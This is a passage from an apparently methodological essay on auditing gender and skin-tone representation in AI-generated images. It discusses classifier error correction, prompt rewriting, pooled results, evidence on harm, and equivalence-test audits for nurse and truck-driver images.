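Researchers also need a rule for pictures with more than one figure. Girrbach and colleagues dropped any picture that showed both a man and a woman, and any prompt left with fewer than 100 of its 200 pictures. Such a rule can discard useful evidence. *DebiasPI* (2025) describes an experiment in which 93 of 200 DALL-E 3 images had two panels, showing a person before and after career success. The panels sometimes showed people of different races or genders. In the 14 images where the skin tone changed, it always became lighter.

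An auditor who drops unclear pictures assumes that they have the same mix of women and men as the clear ones. Suppose an auditor generates 100 images of truck drivers, and 5 show women, 75 show men and 20 show a driver whose face is in shadow. Without the 20, women's share is 6.3%, and the baseline-adjusted ratio against an 8% workforce is 0.77, just below the 0.8 threshold. If better lighting showed that the 20 were three women and 17 men, women's share would be 8% and the ratio 1.0. If it showed that all 20 were men, the ratio would be 0.61. An auditor should therefore report how many pictures were unclear and check whether they could change the result.

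### Correcting for labelling errors

If an auditor knows how often a classifier makes each kind of mistake, a formula can correct the measured share. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, derive it from two error rates. Let *s* be women's true share of the images, meaning the share that careful human raters would find. Let *a* be the fraction of women whom the classifier labels as women, and *f* the fraction of men whom it labels as women. The expected measured share, *m*, is:

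*m* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *f*

Solving for the true share gives:

*s* = (*m* − *f*) ÷ (*a* − *f*)

Suppose 2% of the truck drivers in a model's images look like women, and the classifier labels all of those women correctly but also labels 3% of the men as women.

- Measured share: 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.03 = 4.9%
- True ratio against an 8% baseline: 0.23
- Measured ratio against an 8% baseline: 0.60

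The classifier labels 97% of the images correctly, but more than half of the drivers it labels as women are men. The set fails the four-fifths rule on both the true and measured ratios, but the measured ratio greatly understates the shortfall. The correction, (0.0494 − 0.03) ÷ (1 − 0.03), gives the true share of women, 2%.

Errors can also make a model fail when it should pass. Lyu and colleagues found that BLIP-2 labeled 98.8% of men correctly but only 88.3% of women. If a model's images of nurses matched the workforce at 87% women, BLIP-2 would measure about 77%, and the ratio would be 0.50 instead of 1.0. The same error rates would barely change the result for truck drivers, where a true share of 8% women would be measured as 8.2%. An auditor using BLIP-2 could find the model accurate for truck drivers but wrongly conclude that it was badly skewed for nurses.

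Teo and colleagues tested the correction on generated images that people had labelled by hand. Women were 64.2% of the faces from the generator StyleGAN2. A classifier with an average accuracy of 97% estimated their share at about 61%, and the correction raised this to 63.8%.

The correction works only if the classifier's error rates are the same on the audited images as on the images used to measure them. Teo and colleagues measured CLIP's error rates for gender on photographs of celebrities and found that these rates worked well for Stable Diffusion images. Doing the same for race would be risky, because CLIP's accuracy on white figures differed so much between SDXL and SANA-1.5.

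The auditor also needs a large enough test to measure the error rates. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one reviewer checked DeepFace's gender labels on 50 images and agreed with 48. The exact 95% interval for the disagreement rate runs from 0.5% to 13.7%. The paper acknowledges that the check was small but argues that classifier error couldn't plausibly explain an overall result of 76% men. That is reasonable for such a large skew, but the check is too small for rare groups. In the truck driver example, if *f* were 5% instead of 3%, a measured share of 4.9% would be consistent with no women at all.

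Measuring an error rate of 3% to within one percentage point would take about 1,100 images of men. For a rare group, it may be easier for a person to check every image the software assigns to that group. For 1,000 drivers like those in the example, that would mean checking about 49 images. The auditor would still need to check a sample of the other images for women the software had labelled as men.

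### Merging and splitting skin tones

An auditor who compares the least common group with the most common one can change the result by defining the groups differently. The next table shows this using the shares that Esposito and colleagues reported for three versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, first with all three skin tones separate and then with two of them merged.

| Version | Light, medium, dark | Three groups | Medium and dark merged | Light and medium merged |
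|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81%, 2%, 18% | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuned, captions name ethnicity and gender | 57%, 12%, 32% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Fine-tuned on a balanced mix of skin tones | 39%, 26%, 34% | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.52 |

In the second row, merging medium and dark raises the ratio from 0.21 to 0.77, almost enough to pass. In the third row, the choice of which tones to merge barely affects the ratio, but it changes which group is underrepresented. Light skin is the most common of the three tones, but it becomes the less common group when medium and dark are combined. Merging light and medium instead makes dark skin the underrepresented group. These shares are also uncertain, because they come from the BLIP-2 labels that were only 63.4% accurate.

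Perfectly even output can fail the four-fifths rule because of the categories alone. Suppose a model shows each of the Monk scale's ten skin tones in 10% of its images, and an auditor sorts the tones into light, medium and dark. The most even split puts three tones in each of two groups and four in the third. The groups' shares are then 30%, 30% and 40%, and the ratio of the smallest to the largest is 0.75, below the required 0.8. The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun, has six types, so the same procedure gives three equal groups and a ratio of 1.0.

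Some skews are so large that grouping makes no difference. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, when prompted for "a human being", produced no figures with any of the three darkest Fitzpatrick types. The ratio is 0 whether an auditor uses all six types, three pairs or two halves. Readers can check whether a verdict depends on the grouping if auditors choose the categories before looking at the results and publish the counts for the most detailed ones.

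### Prompts that seem to mean the same thing

Teo and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion four prompts that began "A photo with the face of" and had people label the results:

| End of the prompt | Women | Smaller share ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|
| "an individual" | 18.6% | 0.23 |
| "one person" | 22.6% | 0.29 |
| "a human being" | 26.2% | 0.36 |
| "a person" | 54.8% | 0.82 |

The model passes the two-sided 0.8 test with the last wording and fails with the others. With the same random seed, changing only "one person" to "a person" changed the apparent gender of some figures but not their pose.

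Wording seems to matter less in some later tests. Girrbach and colleagues tested five openings, including "a person", "an individual" and "a colleague", with thousands of prompts and five newer models. The openings had only slight effects, although "an individual" again leaned towards men. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested four openings with two commercial generators. For all four openings, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image mostly drew women and GPT Image 1.5 mostly drew men.

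For occupations, the effect of wording is somewhere in between. Gaintseva and colleagues prompted SDXL for images of eight professions using nine wordings, from a plain "portrait" to a longer description of someone giving a presentation. Depending on the wording, women's share was on average 29.5 to 41.6 percentage points away from 50%. The skew was large with all nine wordings, but its size varied by about 12 points.

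Translating a prompt can make it gender-specific. "A nurse" is gender-neutral in English, but a Spanish speaker normally has to choose between *un enfermero* (a male nurse) and *una enfermera* (a female nurse). An audit in English therefore doesn't establish what Spanish-speaking users will see.

A user's location may also affect the images. The four-model study tested Meta's image generator, Emu, through WhatsApp. When the researchers used a Pakistani phone number to ask for a politician, 86% of the pictures contained a Pakistani flag. When they used a Ghanaian number, the flags were Ghanaian. They had reset the phones beforehand, so they suspected that Meta was using the country code, but the company hadn't confirmed it.

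### Prompts rewritten by the provider

The same study found a more direct reason why a prompt may not be what it seems. It compared DALL-E 3, Emu, SDXL and Stable Cascade, with 50 images per model for each of 30 professions. DALL-E 3 drew more women than men for 28 of the 30 professions, although the researchers had expected it to favour men, as older models had. Women were 76% of its scientists, compared with 32% of Emu's, 4% of SDXL's and none of Stable Cascade's.

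OpenAI's software returned the text it had used along with each picture, and the researchers saw that it always rewrote their prompts. In one case it turned "A Doctor" into a long description of a South Asian woman in a clinic. When they added an instruction not to modify the prompt, the software changed it anyway, this time to describe a Middle Eastern man in his 40s. They suspected that this rewriting explained the skew towards women, but didn't test DALL-E 3 without it. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) also found that OpenAI's rewritten prompts frequently specified gender, race, ethnicity and age.

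When a language model rewrites prompts to make images more diverse, the result can depend on which model is used. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) compared four models on prompts about jobs. Seven of the prompts still produced no images of the underrepresented gender after Llama rewrote them, compared with two for Mistral, one for ChatGPT and none for Claude.

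Prompt rewriting doesn't make an audit invalid, because users' prompts are rewritten too. But a company can change the rewriting instructions without releasing a new image model. The four-model study found that 82% of DALL-E 3's images of doctors and surgeons showed women, but it cites earlier research in which only 29.7% of the model's images of people in medicine did. The prompts were different, but the study suggests that OpenAI might also have changed the system between the two tests. Auditors should therefore record the date they generated the images as well as the model's name.

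When a service returns the rewritten prompts, an auditor should save them. If 80 of 100 rewritten prompts specify a woman, and 80 of the pictures show one, the skew comes from the rewriting rather than the image model.

### When opposite skews cancel out

Combining occupations can make an extremely stereotyped model look perfect. Suppose a model draws every nurse as a woman and every truck driver as a man, and an auditor generates 100 images of each:

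| Images | Women | Men | Smaller share ÷ larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Truck drivers | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Both combined | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |

The combined set gets the best possible score even though each occupation alone gets the worst. A workforce baseline doesn't fix this. If women are 87% of nurses and 8% of truck drivers, the baseline for the combined images is 47.5% women. The model's 50% gives a ratio of 0.90, which also passes.

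The same thing happens to a lesser degree in real results. Gaintseva and colleagues tested their balancing method on SDXL. When they combined all the professions, women's share was only 0.3 percentage points from 50%, which gives a ratio of 0.99. When they measured each profession separately, the average distance from 50% was 18 points. A profession at that distance would have a 68% to 32% split and a ratio of 0.47.

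Cordero and colleagues found that women were 51.6% of the figures across 28 prompts, which gives a ratio of 0.94. But men were 94% of the criminals and 100% of the people described as corrupt, while women were 76% of the people in corporate meetings. Combining racial groups also concealed that there were 822 White men and 466 White women, while every other racial group had more women than men.

Runway's best gender ratio, 0.89, was pooled across 340 prompts, so opposite skews could have cancelled out there too. Lyu and colleagues used a bias score that prevents this by averaging the gaps for individual prompts. The nurses and truck drivers in the example would score 1, the maximum.

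Pooling results from several models can mislead in the same way. The four-model study's results for pictures of surgeons are below, with ratios calculated against the workforce baseline of 25.9% women.

| Model | Women among surgeon images | Ratio against the workforce |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 82% | 0.08 |
| Emu | 18% | 0.63 |
| SDXL | 2% | 0.06 |
| Stable Cascade | 0% | 0 |
| All four combined | 25.5% | 0.98 |

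When images from the four models are pooled, their demographics match the profession's almost exactly. But no single model passes the four-fifths rule, and a person who asks for an image of a surgeon is using only one model.

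## What a ratio below 0.8 would show about harm

Even if an auditor has avoided all these errors and knows that a generator's long-run ratio for some occupation is 0.7, they still have to explain who is worse off because of it.

### Lost jobs and missing pictures

Researchers distinguish allocative harm, where someone loses a job, a loan or another opportunity, from representational harm, which comes from the way pictures or words portray a group. The four-fifths rule tests for allocative harm. The trucking company in the earlier example hired half of the men who applied but only five of the 20 women. At the men's rate, it would have hired 10 women, five more than it did. The 15 women it rejected can ask for a reason.

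The 100 generated truck drivers include five women, three fewer than if they matched a workforce that is 8% women and 45 fewer than if women and men appeared equally often. No woman lost anything when the model drew a man, because the missing figures never existed. If the pictures harm anyone, they harm viewers, or women whom those viewers later judge. The share ratio of 0.05 doesn't measure either harm, and it doesn't change with the number of people who see the pictures.

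Luna and colleagues list five kinds of harm that gender bias in generated images might cause. They use "representational" more narrowly, to mean skews in who appears. The table applies their list to pictures of truck drivers.

| Kind of harm | Example | Would a share ratio detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | Women rarely appear | Yes, once the auditor has chosen a baseline |
| Stereotyping | Drivers are nearly all men and nurses nearly all women | Only if the auditor counts each occupation separately |
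| Dignitary | Female drivers wear revealing clothes | No |
| Quality of service | A request for a female driver produces a female passenger | No |
| Downstream effect on opportunities | Women who see the pictures don't apply for the job | No |

Luna and colleagues treat each harm as a hypothesis about a particular use, and don't infer real-world harm from a skewed measurement alone. By that standard, a ratio of 0.7 is a reason to look for harm, though there may be none.

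### Looking for a counterpart to job-relatedness

In hiring, when the ratio is low, the next question is whether the employer's practice is job-related. The developer of an image generator isn't hiring anyone, so an auditor who uses the ratio needs another standard for deciding when a skew is acceptable.

Accuracy is one possible justification, but it relies on the same figures that an auditor would use for a workforce baseline. A developer might defend a set with 10% women among the truck drivers by pointing out that about 8% of real drivers are women. If the auditor has already compared the images with the workforce, this defense adds nothing. If the auditor has chosen equal shares as the baseline, the developer is asking for a different one. An employer's justification rests on separate evidence, such as the weight of the trucking company's crates.

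The user's purpose is a better candidate, because it can justify a skew that no statistic would. For example, a magazine illustrating an article about women truck drivers has a good reason to want only women in its pictures. But its editor would normally ask for women in the prompt, and audits use neutral prompts, which don't reveal the user's purpose.

A developer who says the model learned the skew from its training data has explained it but hasn't justified it, just as unequal schooling in North Carolina didn't justify Duke Power's diploma requirement.

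Pointing to users' preferences has a similar weakness. The 2015 image search study found that people rated the quality of results higher when the images matched the occupation's usual gender. A developer who relied on such ratings would be defending a stereotype on the grounds that people hold it.

The last stage of a hiring case, where the person suing proposes an equally effective practice with less adverse impact, is easier to apply to AI-generated images. An auditor can ask whether the developer could reduce a skew without making the images worse or much more expensive. The auditor and developer still have to agree on a baseline to determine what counts as a reduction.

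### Whether pictures change beliefs

A skew in pictures matters more if it changes what viewers believe about who does a job. Most experiments on this question used image-search results, not generated pictures.

In the largest of them, *Online images amplify gender bias* (2024), Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues recruited a nationally representative sample of Americans, 423 of whom completed the task. Each participant rated 22 occupations, chosen at random from 54. One group searched Google Images and uploaded a picture for each occupation, another searched Google News and uploaded a written description, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples and guitars. After each upload, participants rated which gender they associated with the occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

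The image group's ratings were on average 0.06 further from neutral than those of either other group, while the text and control groups barely differed. The effect was much larger for some occupations, such as "model", which the text group rated at −0.32 and the image group at −0.62. On a test of how quickly people associate men with science and women with the arts, the image group also showed more implicit bias than the control group, but it didn't differ significantly from the text group. Guilbeault and colleagues call the implicit bias results only suggestive.

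Google's image results would have passed a pooled four-fifths test. Across 685 occupations, women averaged about 42.5% of the faces and 46% of the real workers, which gives a baseline-adjusted ratio of 0.87. The averages hide large skews in individual occupations, and participants in the experiment saw one occupation at a time.

Participants in that experiment chose their own pictures, so it can't show how beliefs vary with the share of women. In the 2015 research, the researchers set the mix of women and men in the pictures. Participants first estimated what percentage of workers in an occupation were women. Two weeks later, they saw eight search results for that occupation and estimated again. The second estimate depended largely on their earlier opinion, but it also rose by about 0.7 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the share of women pictured.

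The next table uses that figure to predict how far a skewed set would lower viewers' estimates, compared with an evenly split set.

| Women in the pictures | Smaller share ÷ larger | Predicted effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 44.4% | 0.80 | −0.4 points |
| 37.5% | 0.60 | −0.9 points |
| 25% | 0.33 | −1.8 points |
| 0% | 0 | −3.5 points |

Given the margin of error, the effect of a set with no women could be anywhere from about 1 to 6 percentage points. Even so, nothing in these estimates makes 0.8 a threshold. The predicted effect on viewers differs by only about 0.04 points between a set with a ratio of 0.79 and one with a ratio of 0.81.

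The experiment couldn't have found a threshold at 0.8. In a set of eight pictures, the most even split after four and four is three and five, which has a ratio of 0.6, so nobody saw a set with a ratio between 0.6 and 1.0. The researchers also fitted a straight line, which can't show a point where the effect suddenly increases.

Pictures may have more influence when viewers know little about a job. Most people already have a fairly firm idea of who works as a nurse or a truck driver. According to a summary by the IPR Digital Media Research Center, Vlasceanu and Amodio showed people fake search results for little-known professions in three studies of 130, 137 and 128 people. Participants who saw more balanced results were more likely to think that women dominated the profession, and they chose to hire more women. This is the most direct evidence here that depiction can lead to allocative harm,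 but the participants weren't filling real jobs.

The same set of pictures, with the same ratio, can also affect two viewers differently. *An Image of Society* (2021) varied the proportions of women and people of colour in search results and asked participants about their impressions of an occupation and whether they would belong in it. Their answers depended on both proportions and on their own race and gender.

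There is less evidence on generated images. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) conclude, in the words of their title, that *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*. Luna and colleagues also list a 2025 study by Sim and others, who gave an implicit bias test to people who had seen generated images and people who hadn't.

In *GLEaN*, Ding, Bent and Wendell (2026) showed 291 Americans evidence of bias in Stable Diffusion XL, either as a data table or as composite portraits, each blended from many generated faces. Both formats reduced participants' trust in AI by a similar, moderate amount. The study shows how people react when they learn that a model is biased, but someone who sees a generated truck driver in a brochure isn't told about the bias.

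None of this research supports a threshold at 0.8 or any other ratio. To look for one, researchers would have to show different groups of viewers sets of images with many demographic shares, including several close to the proposed limit, and check whether the effect jumps at some point. They would also have to decide which changes in belief are harmful. A viewer who overestimates women's share of truck drivers at 20% would move closer to the truth after seeing pictures with 5% women, and further from it after seeing an even split.

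### Equal numbers, unequal pictures

A set of pictures can have a perfect share ratio and still portray women and men very differently. *Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines this by specifying the gender in every prompt, for example "a woman working as" a firefighter. The researchers generated each woman and a matching man from the same random seed, using four open image models and 20 occupations. Half of the people requested were women, so counting them would not reveal differences in how the models portrayed women and men.

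The researchers then had a vision-language model describe each figure's activity, gaze, posture, clothing and equipment without mentioning gender. In images from all four models, women were less often performing a task or looking down at their work, and more often idle, posing or framed as if for a portrait. Men more often held the tools of the job, such as a hose, a mop or a gavel.

The difference in activity was absent when the prompt named no occupation, so the models don't draw all women posing. The difference tended to be larger in occupations with few women. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the model. In one model's pictures of janitors, the gap was nearly 24 years.

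Chakraborty and colleagues used no human raters, but they checked some of the descriptions with a second model. In one model's descriptions, women performed a task 6 percentage points less often than men. In the other's descriptions of the same pictures, the gap was 19 points, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

An auditor can measure activity with a proper ratio of rates, because the prompts set the number of women and men. Suppose 60 of 100 female truck drivers are at the wheel and the rest pose beside the cab, while 80 of 100 male drivers are at the wheel. The rates are 60% and 80%, which gives a ratio of 0.75. An auditor who compared only the shares of images showing women and men, which are equal, would miss this difference.

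The researchers also found a way to reduce the gap. An image's layout forms in the first steps of generation, so their method follows the average of the model's predictions for a man and for a woman during those steps, then follows the user's prompt alone. This reduced the overall gap in posture, activity and equipment by 79% to 97% and took about 20% more computation. The requested gender still appeared in at least 95% of images.

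The improvement had side effects. Part of it came from showing fewer men at work, and perceived skin tone changed in about half of the pairs. An auditor who counted only women and men would have missed almost all of this.

### Three uses of the same generator

If harm depends on who sees a picture and why, an auditor has to consider how people will use it. Luna and colleagues propose starting with the risk categories in the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems more strictly when their uses are more dangerous. They describe three uses of image generators:

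| Use | Risk category | Suggested audit |
|---|---|---|
| Police sketches of suspects | High | Counts, tests for less visible associations and checks on how the images perform in later steps, with detailed records |
| Pictures for media, advertising and health campaigns | Limited | Mainly counts against a stated target, plus checks for stereotyped associations, sexualised images and ignored instructions |
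| Classroom and creative pictures | Minimal | A lighter check that starts with counts |

For each use, an auditor fills in a card that records the setting, how bias might appear there, which harms it might cause and which measurements would detect them. The cards don't set a numerical limit for those measurements. Luna and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework in a complete audit.

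A picture's legal risk category is also an imperfect guide to its influence. Classroom pictures are in the lowest category, but a popular textbook may reach hundreds of thousands of children. Advertising is a single category, although an advertisement recruiting truck drivers can affect who gets hired in a way that an advertisement for trucks can't.

Three examples show how much the appropriate test varies. In the first, a hospital needs one stock photo of a nurse for a leaflet. A picture of one nurse shows only one gender, so its share ratio is always 0. The hospital can reasonably ask whether the nurse looks competent and is doing a nurse's work. Its choice may still add to a wider pattern. When participants in the 2015 research picked one of eight pictures to represent an occupation in a presentation, they tended to pick one showing the gender that was more common in the job.

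In the second example, a publisher prints 40 generated pictures of people at work in a series of textbooks. A count makes sense here because the 40 pictures are all the pupils will see, so there is no sampling error. With 18 women and 22 men, the ratio is 0.82 and the series passes the two-sided test. It would also pass if all 18 women were nurses or teachers and all 22 men were surgeons or engineers, or if the men were working while the women smiled at the camera. The publisher would learn more by listing each figure's job and activity next to their perceived gender.

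The third example is closest to hiring. A trucking company advertises for drivers with six generated pictures, all of men, and some qualified women decide not to apply. Those women lose an opportunity but never appear in the company's records. The company's impact ratio might even be above 0.8 if the few women who do apply are unusually well qualified. The federal guidelines' exception for employers that discourage applicants covers this kind of case.

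The company could measure the effect directly by randomly assigning 10,000 women to see the all-male advertisement and another 10,000 to see a version with both female and male drivers. If 200 women applied after seeing the first and 300 after seeing the second, the application rates would be 2% and 3%, and the company would have lost about 100 female applicants by using the all-male version. An auditor could not have worked that out from the share of women in the pictures.

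### The case for a fixed threshold

There are still reasons to want a fixed limit. Smith and colleagues argue that without one, readers can't easily compare results from different studies, and researchers can present any reduction in bias as fairness. A developer also needs to know when to stop. If Runway had aimed only for "more balanced" images, a rise in the ratio from 0.45 to 0.50 would have counted as success.

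A fixed threshold also makes excuses harder. A company that gets a bad result can always find a more favourable baseline, a different way to group skin tones or a use where the skew seems harmless. If it has committed to a number in advance, it has to admit it missed the target. For this reason, Smith and colleagues want researchers who claim a model is fair to register their criteria before seeing the results.

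Supporters of a threshold don't have to show that harm begins there. A speed limit of 50 km/h is useful because everyone knows it and the police can enforce it, even though danger doesn't begin at exactly 50. On this view, 0.8 could be somewhat arbitrary and still be better than no threshold.

The comparison with speed limits breaks down because people disagree about whether showing fewer women in pictures of nurses would be an improvement at all. Driving more slowly generally makes a crash less severe, so people who disagree about the limit still agree that slower is safer. Smith and colleagues, who favour thresholds, complain that researchers rarely defend the targets on which thresholds are based, including equal shares.

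Developers can also meet a numerical target without solving the problem it was meant to measure. Smith and colleagues warn that a model could reach a 50/50 split and still serve one group badly. *Strike a POSE* reports that an earlier correction method, Fair Diffusion, reduced Stable Diffusion 2.0's overall score for posture, activity and equipment from 0.42 to 0.02, where 0 means no net difference between women and men. But the method had reversed some of the differences (in one pair, the woman mopped while the man stood idle), and these cancelled out others in the overall score. The total size of the differences linked to occupations, ignoring their direction, was 29% larger than before the correction.

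These objections weaken the case for borrowing the 0.8 limit, though they don't rule out fixed limits. Any limit that an auditor publishes before the test would have the same advantages, whether it is 0.7, 0.9 or a range of percentages chosen for textbooks or recruitment advertisements. Auditors who set their own limit would also have to give reasons for it.

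## Auditing nurse and truck-driver images without a selection-rate test

An auditor can judge generated images of nurses and truck drivers without inventing applicants for either job. The auditor must first have a target share of women and a limit on how far the images may be from it.

### A target and a decision rule

Smith and colleagues use "target fairness" for a measure of only the distance from an ideal, and "threshold fairness" for one that adds a decision rule and, ideally, an allowance for uncertainty. They consider target fairness enough for exploring a new model or comparing two, but expect threshold fairness from anyone who certifies a model, approves it for use or announces that its images are now fair.

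A verdict needs both a target and a rule for how far the images can be from it. If 90% of a generator's nurses are women and the target is 87%, the images are 3 percentage points off, but a school still needs a rule to decide whether to accept the generator. A rule without a stated target is also incomplete, because it assumes one implicitly. The two-sided 0.8 test, for example, assumes that the target is equal shares.

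A range also becomes a decision rule only when someone attaches a consequence to it. Naik and Nushi count the occupations within 5 points of the workforce, but that count doesn't determine whether a model is acceptable. The survey lists their study under target fairness in one passage and under threshold fairness in another.

### Planning the audit

A hypothetical publisher sells schools an online course about the US labour market. In one exercise, each pupil asks a built-in image generator for a nurse and then a truck driver, and the class discusses who does these jobs. The publisher wants to know whether the generator is suitable. All counts in this example are also invented.

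The publisher first writes down how the images will be used, who will see them, and the harm it is worried about, which is that pupils will get a wrong idea of who does each job. It could use the cards that Luna and colleagues designed for this purpose. The cards also record why the auditor chose each measurement.

The baseline depends on how the images will be used. Pupils will take these pictures as information about the workforce, so the publisher uses the 2025 labour statistics, in which about 87% of registered nurses and 8% of truck drivers are women.

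Next comes the tolerance band, the range of image shares that the publisher will accept. It fixes the band before generating any images, so that the results can't influence it. It first considers 5 points either side of the baseline, which gives 82% to 92% for nurses and 3% to 13% for truck drivers. Then it works out what the lower limit for truck drivers would mean in classes of 30 pupils:

| Women's long-run share of truck drivers | Classes in which no pupil gets a female driver |
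|---|---|
| 8% | 8% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 3% | 40% |

The publisher decides that 40% of classes is too many and raises the lower limit to 5%. Another publisher might accept 3% or insist on 7%, and could justify its choice in the same way.

Finally, the publisher sets the sample size at 2,000 usable images for each occupation. With this sample size and the label checks described below, a generator that matched the workforce exactly would pass about 96% of the time for truck drivers and over 99% of the time for nurses.

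### Generating and labelling

The publisher collects 200 neutral wordings for each occupation from a trial in which pupils typed their own requests. It generates 10 images from each wording, each with a new random seed. It uses the version of the generator that pupils will use, so the audit includes any prompt rewriting, and it saves the rewritten prompts and the date.

When an image has no clear figure, the publisher reruns the same prompt with another seed. This happens 10 times for nurses and 25 times for truck drivers. Even if all 25 unclear truck-driver images showed women, women's share would rise only from 2.0% to 3.2%, so the publisher reports the number of unclear images and continues the audit.

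The publisher wants to repeat the audit whenever the generator changes, so it uses a classifier to label perceived gender. To measure the classifier's errors, people first label a separate set of the generator's images, 1,000 of women and 1,000 of men. The classifier labels 98% of the women (*a*) and 1% of the men (*f*) as women. The publisher then uses the formula from Teo and colleagues to turn the measured share of women, *m*, into a corrected share, *s*.

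| | Nurses | Truck drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Usable images | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Labelled as women | 1,766 (88.3%) | 59 (2.95%) |
| Women's share after correction | 90.0% | 2.0% |
| 95% interval | 88.1% to 91.9% | 0.9% to 3.1% |
| Tolerance band | 82% to 92% | 5% to 13% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail |

About 20 of the 59 truck drivers labelled as women are probably men.

The interval is the corrected share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the standard error allows for labelling as well as chance:

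√[*D* × *m*(1 − *m*) ÷ *n* + *s*² × *a*(1 − *a*) ÷ *n*ₐ + (1 − *s*)² × *f*(1 − *f*) ÷ *n*_f] ÷ (*a* − *f*)

Here *n* is the number of images, and *n*ₐ and *n*_f are the numbers of women and men in the label check. *D* is the design effect, which is 1.45 if images from the same wording have a correlation of 0.05. The first term inside the square root comes from the sample of images and the other two from the label check. For truck drivers, the label check contributes almost a third of the sum, so generating more images without checking more labels could not narrow the interval below the width set by those two terms.

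### Pass, fail or undecided

The publisher compares the whole interval with the band. An interval inside the band is a pass, one outside is a fail, and one that crosses a limit is undecided. This is an equivalence test, which medical researchers also use to show that two treatments work about equally well.

In an ordinary significance test, the auditor assumes that the generator's long-run share equals the baseline and looks for evidence against that. In an equivalence test, the auditor assumes that the share is outside the band, and the generator passes only if the images make that implausible. For nurses, this means ruling out both a share of 82% or lower and a share of 92% or higher. Checking whether the 95% interval lies inside the band is the same as testing each limit at the 2.5% level. Many researchers use a 90% interval instead, which tests each limit at 5%, so the auditor should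 choose between them in advance.

Significance tests and equivalence tests can easily disagree. In a set of 20 truck-driver images with no women, the share of women doesn't differ significantly from 8%, but that doesn't show that the images match the workforce. The exact interval, 0% to 16.8%, extends beyond both ends of the publisher's band, so an equivalence test is inconclusive. The nurse images, at 90% women, differ significantly from 87% but pass the equivalence test because the publisher decided beforehand that a gap of this size was acceptable.

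A developer who wants a good result from a significance test has a reason to use few images, since a small sample rarely produces a significant difference. An equivalence test removes this incentive because too few images can't produce a pass. Smith and colleagues similarly say that a fairness claim should show that the remaining disparity is small enough, after allowing for sampling and labelling errors.

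If the result is undecided, the auditor needs more images, but the plan should limit the number of extra batches. If the auditor checks the interval after every batch and stops at the first pass, each extra batch makes it more likely that the generator passes by luck.

### Other ways to measure the distance

Researchers often report how far a group's share of the images is from the target instead of the share itself. In these formulas, *s* is that share, *p* is the group's baseline share and Σ is the sum over all groups.

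| Measure | Formula | Nurses | Truck drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in percentage points | *s* − *p* | 90 − 87 = +3 | 2 − 8 = −6 |
| Total variation distance | ½ × Σ\|*s* − *p*\| | ½ × (0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03 | ½ × (0.06 + 0.06) = 0.06 |
| Fairness discrepancy | √Σ(*s* − *p*)² | √(0.03² + 0.03²) = 0.042 | √(0.06² + 0.06²) = 0.085 |

The difference in percentage points is the easiest measure to explain, but, like absolute disparity in jury cases, it does not show how large the gap is relative to the group's own share. A 6-point shortfall removes three-quarters of the female truck drivers but would remove only about 7% of the female nurses.

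Total variation distance is useful when there are more than two groups, but it doesn't show which group is underrepresented. Suppose the baseline for truck drivers is 60% White, 20% Black, 15% Hispanic and 5% from other groups, and the shares in the images are 65%, 20%, 15% and 0%. The distance is only 0.05, although the smallest group has disappeared. It would also be 0.05 if the White share rose by 5 points and the Black share fell by 5.

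Fairness discrepancy squares the gaps, so it gives more weight to one large gap than to several small ones. Suppose one group is 20 percentage points over its target and another is 20 under. The fairness discrepancy is 0.28 and the total variation distance is 0.20. If instead two groups are 10 points over and two are 10 under, the fairness discrepancy falls to 0.20, while the total variation distance stays the same.

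The score is also hard to interpret without its target. *FairGen* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for balancing generated images, scored Stable Diffusion 2.1 at 0.424 against a target of equal shares of women and men, and at 0.847 against a target of 80% women. One would expect both scores if about 80% of the images showed men.

Jiang and colleagues calculate each group's share of the images by averaging the classifier's confidence, which can hide that a group is missing. If a classifier gives every image of a male truck driver a 6% probability of showing a woman, a set with no women will appear to be 6% women.

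None of these measures detects a problem with a combination of attributes unless the auditor counts each combination as a group. Jung, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models*, adapted a measure from research on search results for this purpose:

MPR = the largest value of |average of *c* over the images − average of *c* over the reference population|

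Each *c* is a function that assigns a number to a figure according to its group membership, and the auditor decides how complex these functions may be. If each function can use only one attribute, the measure compares gender and race separately, and if it can combine two, the measure also covers groups such as Black women. When the functions can take only the values 1 and −1, the result is twice the largest total variation distance across the allowed sets of attributes.

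The next table gives an invented example for nurses.

| | Black women | Other women | Black men | Other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference population | 14% | 73% | 2% | 11% |
| Images | 7% | 83% | 9% | 1% |

Women's share is 87% in the reference population and 90% in the images, and the Black share is 16% in both. When gender and race are scored separately, the score is 2 × 0.03, or 0.06. When they are combined, the gaps for the four groups are 7, 10, 7 and 10 points, so the total variation distance is 0.17 and the score is 0.34. An auditor who checked gender and race separately would find only the 3-point gap in women's share, and would miss that the generator draws nine out of ten male nurses as Black and shows Black women at half their share of the reference population.

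The score alone doesn't show which group is affected, so an auditor should publish the table as well. Auditing more attributes requires many more images. Jung and colleagues note that 27 attributes can produce over 7 billion combinations, so measuring them all would take about as many samples as there are people in the world. Simpler functions need fewer images but may miss some combinations.

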